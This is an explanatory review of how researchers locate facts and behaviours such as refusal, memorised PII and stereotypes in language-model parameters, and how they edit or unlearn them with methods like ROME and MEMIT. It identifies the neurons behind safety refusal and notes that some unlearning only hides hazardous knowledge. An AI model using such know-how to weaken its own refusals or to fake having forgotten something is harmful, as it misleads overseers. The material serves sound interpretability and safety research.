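# Locating and editing knowledge in language model parameters to change security, privacy and fairness behaviour

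## What does it mean for knowledge to be located in a model's parameters?

Knowledge localisation means identifying the parts of a large language model responsible for a piece of knowledge or a behaviour. Model editing means changing a specific fact or behaviour in a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Together they suggest a way to repair a model by finding the small part that produces a leaked phone number, an insecure coding habit or a stereotype, and changing only that part. Whether this can work depends a good deal on what "located" means, and researchers use the word in more than one sense.

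### Parameters, activations and layers

A language model takes in text and calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The calculation uses two kinds of numbers, parameters and activations. Training sets the parameters, also called weights, which then stay the same for every prompt. The model computes activations as it processes a particular input, so these differ from prompt to prompt. The model has no separate database of facts. If it completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", whatever makes it do so is in the weights, and becomes visible only in the activations produced by that prompt.

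Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, meaning a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes each block as having two halves. The attention half moves information between positions in the text, using several independent units called heads. The other half, a feed-forward network usually called the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, works on each position separately. Both halves add their output to a running vector called the residual stream, which later blocks take as input. Because these outputs are added, researchers can split the final prediction into contributions from individual components. Without that property, it would make little sense to ask which component a fact comes from.

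Most work on stored knowledge concentrates on the MLP layers, partly because of their size. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) report in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* that these layers contain two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, with 8d² weights per block compared with 4d² for attention, where d is the length of the residual-stream vector.

### What one neuron does

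An MLP layer contains thousands of hidden units, called neurons. Each has two sets of weights: a key, which determines what the neuron responds to, and a value vector, through which it writes to the layer's output. The layer first compares its input x with every key, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. A simple function f then processes each sum. In the classic version f replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is the neuron's activation, m. The layer then multiplies every value vector v by its neuron's activation and adds them all together:

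mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ

The formula leaves out a constant term. Many recent models also use a gate to compute the activation, as Zhang and colleagues note, but the second step is still a weighted sum of fixed vectors.

A toy layer with three neurons shows what this allows. Its input and output vectors have two entries each. The first entry of the output favours "Paris" as the next word, and the second favours "Lyon". The layer receives the prompt "The capital of France is" as x = (1, 1).

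| Neuron | Key | Activation | Value vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 2 | (2, 0) | (4, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| 3 | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |

The contributions add up to (4.5, 3.5), so "Paris" scores higher than "Lyon". Halving the activation of neuron 1 changes the sum to (2.5, 3.5), which changes the answer to "Lyon".

That intervention lasts for a single run. A developer could make the change permanent by halving the neuron's value vector from (2, 0) to (1, 0), which gives the same output of (2.5, 3.5) on this prompt. But the new weights apply to every prompt, including those the developer didn't mean to affect. For example, when another prompt reaches the layer as x = (2, −1), the activations are 1, 0 and 1, and the edit changes the output from (3, 1) to (2, 1). "Paris" still has the higher score, but its margin is halved.

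### Layers as memories

Geva and colleagues proposed reading the formula as a memory in which the key detects a pattern in the text so far and the value vector holds information about what is likely to come next. They tested the idea on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons per layer. They randomly chose 160 keys, retrieved the 25 training passages that most activated each one, and asked graduate students in language processing to look for repeated patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to surface features, such as a passage ending in the word "substitutes", while keys in the upper layers more often responded to topics, such as television shows.

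The evidence for the value half is weaker. Geva and colleagues converted each value vector into a ranking of possible next words and checked whether the top-ranked word matched the word that followed the key's strongest trigger passage. In the first ten layers, the two almost never matched. From layer 11, the match rate rose to about 3.5%, far above chance (0.0004%), but most neurons still had no match.

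The memory interpretation also does not imply one neuron per fact. The students found 3.6 patterns per key on average, and a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer. In at least about 68% of cases, the layer's top word was not the top word of any of its value vectors, so the prediction usually came from a mixture of vectors. There may therefore be no single neuron that holds "Paris" for an editor to change.

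### Superposition, and the recent case against it

One explanation for such mixing is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is roughly a property of the input that the network tracks. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were common, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

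A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n. A model can therefore represent more features than it has dimensions by using nearly perpendicular directions. These features interfere with each other, because one active feature looks like faint traces of others. But rare features seldom occur together, and the function f can filter out small traces, so the extra features are often worth the interference. If a real MLP layer works like this, a feature is a direction across many neurons, and each neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it takes part in several unrelated features. Changing a neuron to remove a fact would then disturb the other features it helps represent.

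Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what carries over from toy models to real networks, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still classes superposition as a hypothesis. Even so, the hypothesis led much of the field to stop studying neurons directly and to train sparse autoencoders, separate networks that re-describe a model's activations as a longer list of features that are meant to be cleaner.

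In 2026 several groups returned to neurons as a unit of analysis. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. In October, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, treated the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation as separate "neuron poles" and estimated that roughly 90% of those in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main function. Cammarata warns that this figure depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as a single function. The technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), accepts that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

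Shone and Dunlap (2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, found a similar result with a different method in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They examined each neuron's output as well as the inputs that activate it, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the writer of the Gospel of John, but its output has the same function in both cases, which is to make the word "John" more likely. This single function makes the neuron easier to understand, but editing it is still risky, because weakening it to damage the model's knowledge of the program could also damage its knowledge of the Gospel's writer.

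A fact can be spread across many neurons even if researchers can tell what each neuron does. Shone and Dunlap report that many neurons usually have to change before a model gets a fact wrong. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep active on each token to hold their prediction error within 2.9% of normal. The smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed 37.9% of its neurons, or about 14,000, and the largest needed 21.5%, or about 286,000. Linsefors (2026) takes what may be a middle position on superposition, arguing in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that something like it occurs in the residual stream and not in the neurons. On balance, the 2026 work makes it more plausible that researchers can tell what a neuron does, but gives much less support to the idea that a given fact is stored in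 only a few neurons.

### Three senses of "localised"

Someone who calls a fact localised may be making any of three claims. The representational claim is that an observer can recover the information from a small set of units, for example by training a simple classifier on their activations. The key-value experiment with the graduate students produced this kind of evidence. The causal claim is that intervening on a small set of units changes the behaviour, as halving neuron 1 did in the toy layer. The editable claim is that updating only a bounded set of weights can change the fact and leave other knowledge intact.

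These can differ greatly. Suppose a model has memorised the email address of someone named Dana Whitlock and prints it when asked.

Information can be readable from a group of neurons even if the model doesn't use them to produce it and editing them can't change it cleanly. Suppose twenty neurons in an early layer fire in a distinctive pattern for a woman's name, and a classifier trained on that pattern can pick out her address from a thousand candidates. The model produces the address by another route, so switching off the twenty neurons changes nothing. Retraining them doesn't help either, because they also fire for every other name, in different proportions, and any update strong enough to alter her address garbles other people's.

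Suppose an attention head in a middle layer signals that the prompt is a request for contact details. Switching the head off stops the model from outputting Dana's address, so the head is causally necessary for that output. But its signal is the same for every person, so no classifier could extract her address from it. Editing the head's weights would suppress everyone's contact details, including hers.

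Finally, a weight matrix in a late MLP layer has nothing to do with Dana. Her address can't be read from its output, and the model prints the address just as well without it. A developer trains only this matrix until the model replies that it doesn't have her address, and checks that it still gives other people's addresses. The edit works because a late layer can overwrite what earlier layers supply. The address is still where it was, and the classifier in the early layer still finds it.

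In real models, the three kinds of location may often coincide, but the definitions do not guarantee this, so it has to be tested. The last case also shows why a successful edit is weak evidence about where knowledge is stored. To argue that a region is special, a researcher has to show that an equally large edit elsewhere works less well.

### Security, privacy and fairness

In the research covered here, security behaviour means refusing harmful requests and writing code without vulnerabilities. A typical vulnerability occurs when a program inserts a user's text directly into a database command, which lets an attacker add their own commands. Privacy behaviour means not revealing personally identifiable information (PII) memorised from the training text, such as an email address or phone number. Repeating an address that the user has just typed does not count as revealing memorised PII. Fairness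 behaviour means not favouring stereotypes, for instance not treating "she" as the more likely pronoun for a nurse and "he" for an engineer when the text doesn't indicate gender.

One notion of location is unlikely to suit all these targets equally well, because they differ in kind. A phone number is a single item, and we can check whether the model still produces it. Refusal and stereotyping are patterns of behaviour across thousands of prompts, and a model that refuses to explain how to make a bomb may still contain all the relevant chemistry.

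### Why change only a part?

The most thorough way to remove something from a model is to delete it from the training data and train again, but each correction then requires a full training run. Fine-tuning, which continues training an existing model on a smaller set of examples, takes far less computation. But ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight, and a model tuned to refuse bomb recipes may also start refusing to help with chemistry homework. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to have their personal data erased in many circumstances, and these requests come in one person at a time. A small, confined update would suit such requests if developers could rely on it.

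An edit normally replaces an old answer with a definite new one, such as the name of a country's new prime minister. Unlearning instead changes a trained model so that it loses specified knowledge and keeps the rest. Developers use a forget set of examples to specify the knowledge to remove and a retain set to specify the knowledge to keep. For Dana Whitlock, the forget set might hold every passage that contains her address, and the retain set might hold other people's biographies. A retain set is only a sample of what the model should keep, so damage to knowledge outside it can go unnoticed.

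Showing that a model has lost knowledge is also harder than showing that its answer has changed. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined publicly released models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods appeared to have hidden the knowledge rather than removed it, much like the late-layer edit in Dana's case.

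## How do researchers find the parameters behind a behaviour?

To find the weights that make a model print Dana Whitlock's email address, a developer could in principle change each weight in turn and check whether the address disappears. This would take far too long with several billion weights, so researchers test larger parts of the model or use gradients to estimate the effect of small parts. A gradient is the rate at which an output, such as the probability of an answer, changes when one number inside the model changes slightly. Computing the gradients for all the weights takes little computation, because it needs only one backward pass through the model, but estimates based on them can be wrong for large changes. Zhang and colleagues point out that the computation needed for direct intervention grows in proportion to the number of parts tested, so many studies use gradients to choose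 a shortlist and then check it by intervening.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues developed causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) to find the activations that matter most when a model recalls a fact. It is a form of activation patching, which means replacing an activation in one run of a model with one saved from another run. The method uses three kinds of run on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

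1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers save its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The model can no longer identify the subject, and "Seattle" becomes less likely.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back the saved activation at one layer and one token. The rest of the computation then continues from there.

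Two differences in the probability of "Seattle" summarise the result:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

If the three probabilities are 0.80, 0.10 and 0.45, the total effect is 0.70 and the indirect effect is 0.35, so restoring this one activation recovers half of the probability the noise removed. The researchers repeat the third run for every layer and token. A 48-layer model and a ten-token prompt require 480 restored runs per fact.

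Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They added noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream to its original value at layer 15, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the output of an MLP layer at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

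The residual stream at layer 15 contains what all earlier layers have written, so restoring it doesn't show which layer's contribution mattered. To find out, Meng and colleagues repeated the restorations while holding the MLP outputs at that token in their corrupted state. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer helped the model produce the fact, while restoring higher layers helped almost as much as before. Doing the same with the attention outputs had no such effect. This suggests that MLP layers in the middle of the model are essential for getting from the subject's name to the fact.

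These results support a causal claim about activations, but tracing changes no weights, so it can't show by itself where the model stores a fact. Meng and colleagues then tested their interpretation with a weight-editing method called ROME. Tracing can also miss components that work the same way for every subject. The noise hides only the subject, so these components have nearly the same activations in the clean and corrupted runs, and restoring them changes little. For example, tracing would probably miss the attention head that signals a request for contact details, even though switching that head off stops the model from printing Dana's address.

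### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, searched for individual neurons instead of layers. They studied BERT, a 12-layer model that fills in blanks, using prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is __". They scored each MLP neuron with integrated gradients, a method that raises the neuron's activation from zero to its normal value, ā, and adds up the gradients along the way:

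score = ā × ∫₀¹ P′(αā) dα

Here P(a) is the probability of the right answer when the neuron's activation is a, P′ is the gradient of that probability, and α runs from 0 to 1.

As an invented example, a neuron has P(a) = sigmoid(a − 1). The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. If the neuron's normal activation is 2, the exact score is P(2) − P(0) = 0.731 − 0.269 = 0.462. A computer approximates the integral in steps. With four steps, at activations of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, the gradients are 0.235, 0.250, 0.235 and 0.197. Multiplying their average by 2 gives about 0.458. Dai and colleagues used 20 steps.

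A score that takes less compute multiplies the neuron's normal activation by the gradient at that activation. For this neuron that gives 2 × 0.197 = 0.393, which is 15% too low. The error grows where the curve flattens. If the neuron's normal activation were 6, this score would be 0.04, although the neuron adds 0.72 to the probability.

The exact score for one neuron on its own is the probability lost when researchers switch it off. Measuring this directly would take one run per neuron, and this version of BERT has 36,864 of them. Using gradients is faster if researchers scale a whole layer together, because one backward pass then gives the gradient for every neuron in that layer. But each neuron's score then also depends on its neighbours' activations.

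A neuron may also score highly because it responds to a prompt's wording rather than to the fact. Dai and colleagues therefore used about nine phrasings of each fact. For each phrasing, they kept the neurons that scored more than 20% of the maximum, then discarded those that did not recur across most phrasings. The search took 13.3 seconds per fact and left 4.13 neurons on average, mostly in the top layers. The number is small partly because they adjusted the recurrence threshold until the average fell between two and five.

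Switching off the selected neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Changing neurons chosen only for their high activation had almost no effect. This is evidence that the selected neurons causally affect the answer, but a 29% fall leaves most of its probability in place. Pairs of facts with the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while pairs with different relations shared almost none. Some of the selected neurons may therefore be involved in the relation as a whole, so editing them to change Ireland's capital could also change the model's answers about other countries' capitals.

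The original method handles only one-word answers in a fill-in-the-blank model. Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, adapted it to Llama-2-7B, whose MLP layers use a gate. They turned each question into multiple choice and scored neurons for the correct option letter. Neurons that promote the letter "B" then look like neurons for biology, so the researchers gave less weight to neurons that scored highly across many questions and removed the most common ones. On school subjects, switching off the selected neurons changed the answers to related questions 5.6 times as much as the answers to unrelated ones, compared with 1.1 times without these corrections.

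### Contrasting activations

A model can decline a request in many ways, so refusal has no single right answer for researchers to trace. They often look instead for neurons whose activations differ between two conditions.

Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *NeST*, gave a safety-trained model harmful prompts, such as "How to make a bomb?", and harmless ones, such as "What is LLM?". They recorded each neuron's highest activation in the prompt, because an average over all the tokens could drown out the one or two words that reveal the harmful intent. For each layer they then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from these activations, h, whether the prompt is harmful:

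P(harmful) = sigmoid(c₁h₁ + c₂h₂ + … + b)

The coefficients c and the constant b belong to the probe, not the language model. A large positive coefficient means that high activation of that neuron points to a harmful prompt. To compare coefficients across layers, Behrouzi and colleagues subtracted the layer's average coefficient from each coefficient and divided the result by the layer's standard deviation. They kept neurons with a positive coefficient and a standardised value above a threshold. For example, if the average is 0, the standard deviation is 0.1 and the threshold is 3, a neuron with a coefficient of 0.35 is kept because its standardised value is 3.5, while a neuron with a coefficient of 0.15 is dropped because its standardised value is 1.5.

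This method takes little compute, needing one forward pass per prompt and a small classifier per layer. But a probe shows only that neurons carry information about harmfulness, which is the representational sense of localisation. It can also overlook a neuron when two carry the same signal, because the probe may put most of the weight on the other.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, compared two models instead of two kinds of prompt. They ran a model on the same text before and after safety training and scored each neuron by the typical size of the change in its activation:

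change score = √(average of (a_after − a_before)²)

The average covers the tokens of the model's response. *SafeSeek* (2026) gives a simpler score, the average absolute difference on harmful instructions. Either score makes sense only if a neuron has the same function in both models. Chen and colleagues ensured this with a training method that rescales activations and leaves the original weights unchanged.

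The researchers then tested the ranking by replacing the activations of the 20,000 highest-scoring neurons in the model without safety training with those from the safety-trained model, at every token as it generated its response. This restored more than 90% of the safety improvement. Doing the same with an equal number of random neurons from the same layers had no effect. The high-scoring neurons make up 2.9% to 5.7% of all neurons in the three models tested, so the result is causal evidence for the role of a fairly large group rather than a handful of refusal neurons.

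Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, combined a probe with an intervention in models that process text and images. They use "neuron" more broadly than usual, for any single entry in the output of several parts of a layer, including attention, which gives about a million candidates. The probe narrowed these to around 2,000. For each one, they replaced the activation with its average on safe prompts and measured how much less likely the model became to start its response with a refusal. They kept a candidate only if its effect stood out from those of 300 control neurons. Because other neurons can take over when one stops working, they repeated the search twice while holding the neurons they had already found at their safe-prompt averages.

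Li and colleagues wanted the probe to detect refusal, not just dangerous subjects, so they labelled examples by the model's response. However, they kept only harmful prompts that the model refused and safe prompts that it answered. The two groups therefore differ in both subject and response, and because the probe could have relied on either, their intervention is stronger evidence than the probe.

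### Scoring weights directly

Causal tracing, integrated gradients and activation contrasts all score activations. To decide which weights to update, a developer can score the weights instead. A common score is |weight × gradient|, using the gradient of a loss that measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones. Setting a weight to zero changes the loss by roughly this amount. The size of the gradient alone estimates the effect of a small change to the weight. The two scores can disagree because deleting a weight that is already near zero makes little difference, but updating it may still be effective.

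In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024), researchers used only the gradient to choose which weights to train. They selected the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients and trained only those for ten steps, to make a model forget memorised paragraphs while keeping its other continuations. This worked as well as training all the weights.

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WAGLE*, built the need to protect other knowledge into the score. Suppose a developer rescales one weight slightly and then readjusts the model so that it still performs well on the retain set. Their score estimates how much the forget loss changes as a result, where the forget loss is a number that falls as the model forgets:

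score = weight × forget gradient − (1/γ) × retain gradient × forget gradient

The first part is weight × gradient, and the second accounts for the readjustment. Calculating the readjustment exactly would require knowing how every pair of weights jointly affects the retain loss, which is impractical for billions of weights. Jia and colleagues replace these pairwise effects with one constant, γ, which represents how sharply the retain loss curves.

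Two invented weights show how much γ matters:

| Weight | Value | Forget gradient | Retain gradient | Weight × forget gradient | WAGLE score, γ = 1 | WAGLE score, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.098 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.02 | −0.7 |

WAGLE ranks weights by the absolute value of their scores, so weight A comes first when γ is 1 and weight B comes first when γ is 0.1. The readjustment cancels most of the original change to B when γ is 1, but is several times larger than that change when γ is 0.1.

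Jia and colleagues set γ separately for each task, from 10⁻⁶ for forgetting fictional authors to 10⁶ for reducing toxic output. At 10⁻⁶, the second part of the formula dominates whenever the retain gradient is larger than a millionth of the weight. They also tuned the number of weights to update for each task, so the weights WAGLE selects depend partly on tuning and partly on how the model stores the knowledge.

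*To Forget or Not?* (Tian, Liang and colleagues, 2024) proposes MemFlex, a method that selects whole modules of the model instead of single weights. MemFlex replaces the correct answers in the forget set with random ones, calculates the gradients, and averages them over five repetitions. It then does the same for the retain set. A module qualifies for updating if its forget gradient is large and points in a sufficiently different direction from its retain gradient. MemFlex compares the directions using the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, a module with a forget gradient of (3, 1) would qualify if its retain gradient were (−1, 3), which gives a cosine of 0. It would not qualify if its retain gradient were (6, 2), which gives a cosine of 1, because an update that erased the unwanted knowledge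 would also erase the wanted knowledge.

Both methods need gradients for the forget and retain sets before unlearning starts. Having fewer weights to train partly offsets this extra computation. In a test on private data, MemFlex took 3.0 seconds per training step, compared with 4.0 for a method that updated all modules using the same two sets.

Scores of this kind are the closest to the editable sense of localisation, because developers use them to choose which weights to train. A high score is still only a prediction based on the gradient at the current weights.

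### Reading value vectors as words

At its final layer, the model converts the residual stream into scores for possible next tokens. Researchers can apply the same conversion to a neuron's value vector, v, because it has the same length as the residual stream. Each token's score is e · v, the dot product of the token's output vector, e, and v. When the neuron's activation is positive, it makes tokens with high scores more likely. In the toy layer of three neurons, neuron 1 has the value vector (2, 0), which favours "Paris".

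*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) separates this fixed score, e · v, from the neuron's activation, m, which varies with the prompt. The neuron multiplies a token's relative probability by Euler's number (about 2.718) raised to the power m(e · v). If m(e · v) is 0.7, the token's probability roughly doubles relative to that of a token with a score of zero. This is the effect on the prediction read off at that layer, which later layers can still change.

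Graduate students in language processing looked for patterns in the top 30 tokens of a random sample of value vectors. One vector in GPT-2 promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi". The students could assign 37% of the top tokens in GPT-2 to some concept, compared with 16% for random vectors. In a model trained on Wikipedia, the figures were 55% and 23%. The comparison matters because people can find patterns in almost any list of words.

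Vocabulary projection takes little compute and needs no prompts, but interpreting the results is slow. The students spent an average of 8.5 minutes on each vector, so reading all of the roughly 37,000 in the smallest GPT-2 would take one person about 5,200 hours. The method can also miss the relevant neurons. When Chen and colleagues projected the value vectors of their top safety neurons, none of the top tokens related to safety. The method supports claims about what a neuron's weights represent, and it works best when the behaviour depends directly on particular words.

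### Moving weights between two models

Activation patching can't separate a component that supplies information from one that passes it on. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model who starred in a new film. An early MLP layer produces the actor's name, and a later attention head, which fine-tuning didn't change, copies it to the end of the prompt. Putting the head's activation from the fine-tuned model into the original model would make it give the actor's name. Putting in the head's weights would do nothing, because they are the same in both models and the name never reaches the head. Putting in the early layer's fine-tuned weights would make the model give the name. Swapping weights therefore tests what training changed in a component, while swapping activations also brings in everything that earlier components computed.

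Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, used this idea to study facts that models learn in fine-tuning. They run the original model but replace some of its weight matrices with the fine-tuned versions while it processes chosen tokens. For component c at token position t:

weights used = fine-tuned weights if the mask γ_c(t) is 1, and original weights if it is 0

The mask γ is unrelated to the constant in WAGLE. The researchers can choose any combination of components and positions, and each combination needs its own run.

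Nief and colleagues fine-tuned four models on invented facts about films and actors, then asked them for an actor's co-star. The results point to two pathways. In the enrichment pathway, the model adds the new information while it processes the first actor's name, and later components carry it forward. In the recall pathway, the model retrieves the information at the last token, just before it answers. Using fine-tuned weights at both places nearly restored the accuracy of the fully fine-tuned model, while using them everywhere else left accuracy close to zero. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top five choices, so the right name may not always have been its first choice.

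In some cases one pathway was enough for recall. Recall was stronger in the newer Gemma and Llama 3 models than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia. In the newer models, most of the recall effect came from the MLP layers in the last quarter of the model and from the attention matrices that write to the residual stream. The pattern also appeared when researchers trained Gemma on Wikipedia articles about 20 recent films, although each pathway was weaker on its own.

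If either pathway can supply a fact, changing the weights behind one may leave the model able to answer through the other, which complicates the search for a single place to edit. The experiment also doesn't directly identify which weights to edit, because it switches weights from token to token, whereas an ordinary edit applies to every token.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, work at a finer scale. They move the weights of one attention head or one MLP neuron from an instruction-tuned model into its original version, for all tokens. They first find a direction in the tuned model's activations that represents following a particular instruction, such as writing only in capital letters. F measures how closely a model's activations match that direction:

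score = (F_patched − F_original) / (F_tuned − F_original)

A score of 0.1 means the swapped weights close a tenth of the gap between the models. Testing every neuron this way took 25 hours for a 3-billion-parameter model and about 20 days for a 13-billion-parameter one. Sun and colleagues therefore also use a gradient estimate, which multiplies the difference between the two models' weights by the gradient of F. This took 6 seconds for the smaller model and 28 seconds for the larger one. The top 1,000 neurons found by the two methods overlapped by 80% in the smaller model, but only 49% in the larger one.

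In the capital-letters task, activation patching mainly picked out attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching picked out neurons in early layers. Disabling the heads badly damaged the behaviour, but restoring them in the original model brought little of it back. Restoring the early neurons brought back much more. Sun and colleagues conclude that the heads probably pass on a signal that the early neurons help create.

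Both swapping methods need two models with the same architecture, one with the behaviour and one without. The methods suit refusal training or a recently learned fact. They usually can't be used for an email address memorised during the original training, because researchers don't have an otherwise identical model that never saw the address.

The table compares the methods. None of them alone can show that the parameters are editable, because that requires updating the parameters and checking what else the update changed.

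| Method | Unit it picks out | Main cost | Sense of localisation it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | A layer's activation at one token | One run per layer and token | Causal, for activations |
| Knowledge neurons | An MLP neuron | Repeated gradients for several phrasings of a fact | Causal, for activations, if switching the neuron off confirms the score |
| Activation contrast and probing | A neuron or group of neurons | One pass per prompt, plus a small classifier or a second model | Representational, or causal if patching confirms it |
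| WAGLE | A single weight | Gradients for the forget and retain sets | A candidate for the editable claim |
| MemFlex | A whole module | Repeated gradients for the forget and retain sets | A candidate for the editable claim |
| Vocabulary projection | A value vector | Little computation, but minutes of human reading per vector | Representational, for weights |
| Dynamic weight grafting | Weight matrices at chosen tokens | A second model and one run per combination | Causal, for parameters |
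| Weight patching | The weights of one head or neuron | A second model and one swap per component, or a quick gradient estimate | Causal, for parameters |

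## How can only the chosen parameters be changed?

A developer with a shortlist of neurons or weights can change them in several ways. The simplest is to scale a neuron up or down. Editing formulas compute new weights for a whole matrix in one step. Masked training runs ordinary gradient descent on the shortlisted weights and freezes the rest.

### Turning neurons down

As in the toy layer, a developer can permanently weaken a neuron by scaling down its value vector, or switch it off by setting the vector to zero. This requires no training, but it can only weaken or strengthen existing contributions, so it is better at suppressing an answer than at replacing one. Halving neuron 1 changed "Paris" to "Lyon" only because other neurons already pushed the output towards "Lyon".

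The damage depends greatly on which neurons the developer picks. In *Edit Less, Achieve More*, Liu, Sun and colleagues sorted neurons in Llama-2-7B by whether they were active across several biology and chemistry tests or in only one. Switching off the ten highest-scoring neurons specific to college biology lowered accuracy on that test by about 2 percentage points, from 37.5%. Switching off the ten highest-scoring general neurons lowered it to 4.2%. That is well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the model had lost more than biology knowledge. It was producing brackets and stray words instead of option letters.

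### A formula for one new fact

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues used to check their causal-tracing results, changes the model's answer by editing one matrix, W, whose columns are the value vectors of one MLP layer. The layer's output is Wk, the same weighted sum as before, where k is the list of all the layer's neuron activations. Meng and colleagues call k a key because it determines what the layer retrieves. This differs from the key of a single neuron, which is a set of weights.

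To make a model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME needs three ingredients:

1. The key k\* is the layer's activations at the last token of "Space Needle". Meng and colleagues average it over 50 short random texts placed before the name, so that it doesn't depend on one context.
2. The desired value v\* is an output vector that makes the model answer "Paris". Gradient descent finds this vector while the weights stay fixed. A penalty limits changes to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the subject as the same kind of thing.
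3. The key covariance is C = KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys from ordinary text. Meng and colleagues estimate it from Wikipedia. It records how strongly the neurons fire, alone and together.

The new matrix Ŵ has to satisfy Ŵk\* = v\* exactly. Among all the matrices that do, ROME picks the one with the smallest total squared error on the old keys, ‖ŴK − V‖², where V holds the outputs that belong to those keys. The standard method for minimising one quantity while holding another fixed (Lagrange multipliers) gives

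ŴC = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ

where Λ is a vector still to be found. Meng and colleagues assume that training has already made W the best fit for the old keys, which means WC = VKᵀ. Subtracting this from the line above leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ, and therefore

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Inserting this into Ŵk\* = v\* gives the missing vector:

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

Λ points from the old output towards the desired one, and C⁻¹k\* sets how much of Λ is added to each neuron's value vector. The update is called "rank one" because it moves every value vector along the same line.

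The toy layer shows the effect of the covariance. On "The capital of France is", its activations are (2, 1, 0.5) and its output is (4.5, 3.5), which favours "Paris". Suppose the desired output is (3, 5), which favours "Lyon", and that neuron 1 is the most active on ordinary text and neuron 2 the least. For simplicity, C is diagonal. Then Λ is (−1, 1).

| Neuron | k\* | Entry of C | C⁻¹k\* | Change to value vector | New value vector |
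|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 0.2 | (−0.2, 0.2) | (1.8, 0.2) |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (−1, 1) | (−1, 4) |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.2 | (−0.2, 0.2) | (0.8, 1.2) |

Neuron 2 receives most of the change, even though neuron 1 is twice as active on this prompt, because changing neuron 1 would affect the model's outputs on more of the other text. For the other prompt from the earlier example, with activations (1, 0, 1), the output moves from (3, 1) to (2.6, 1.4), so "Paris" still has the higher score. Without the covariance, it would have moved to about (2.3, 1.7). ROME therefore reduces side effects on average, but they can still occur on any particular prompt.

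In a test on 10,000 question-answering facts, each edited separately, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

### Thousands of facts at once

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the formula to large batches in a method called MEMIT. The columns of K₁ are now the keys of all the new facts, and R holds the gap between the desired and current output for each one. The change to the matrix is

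Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

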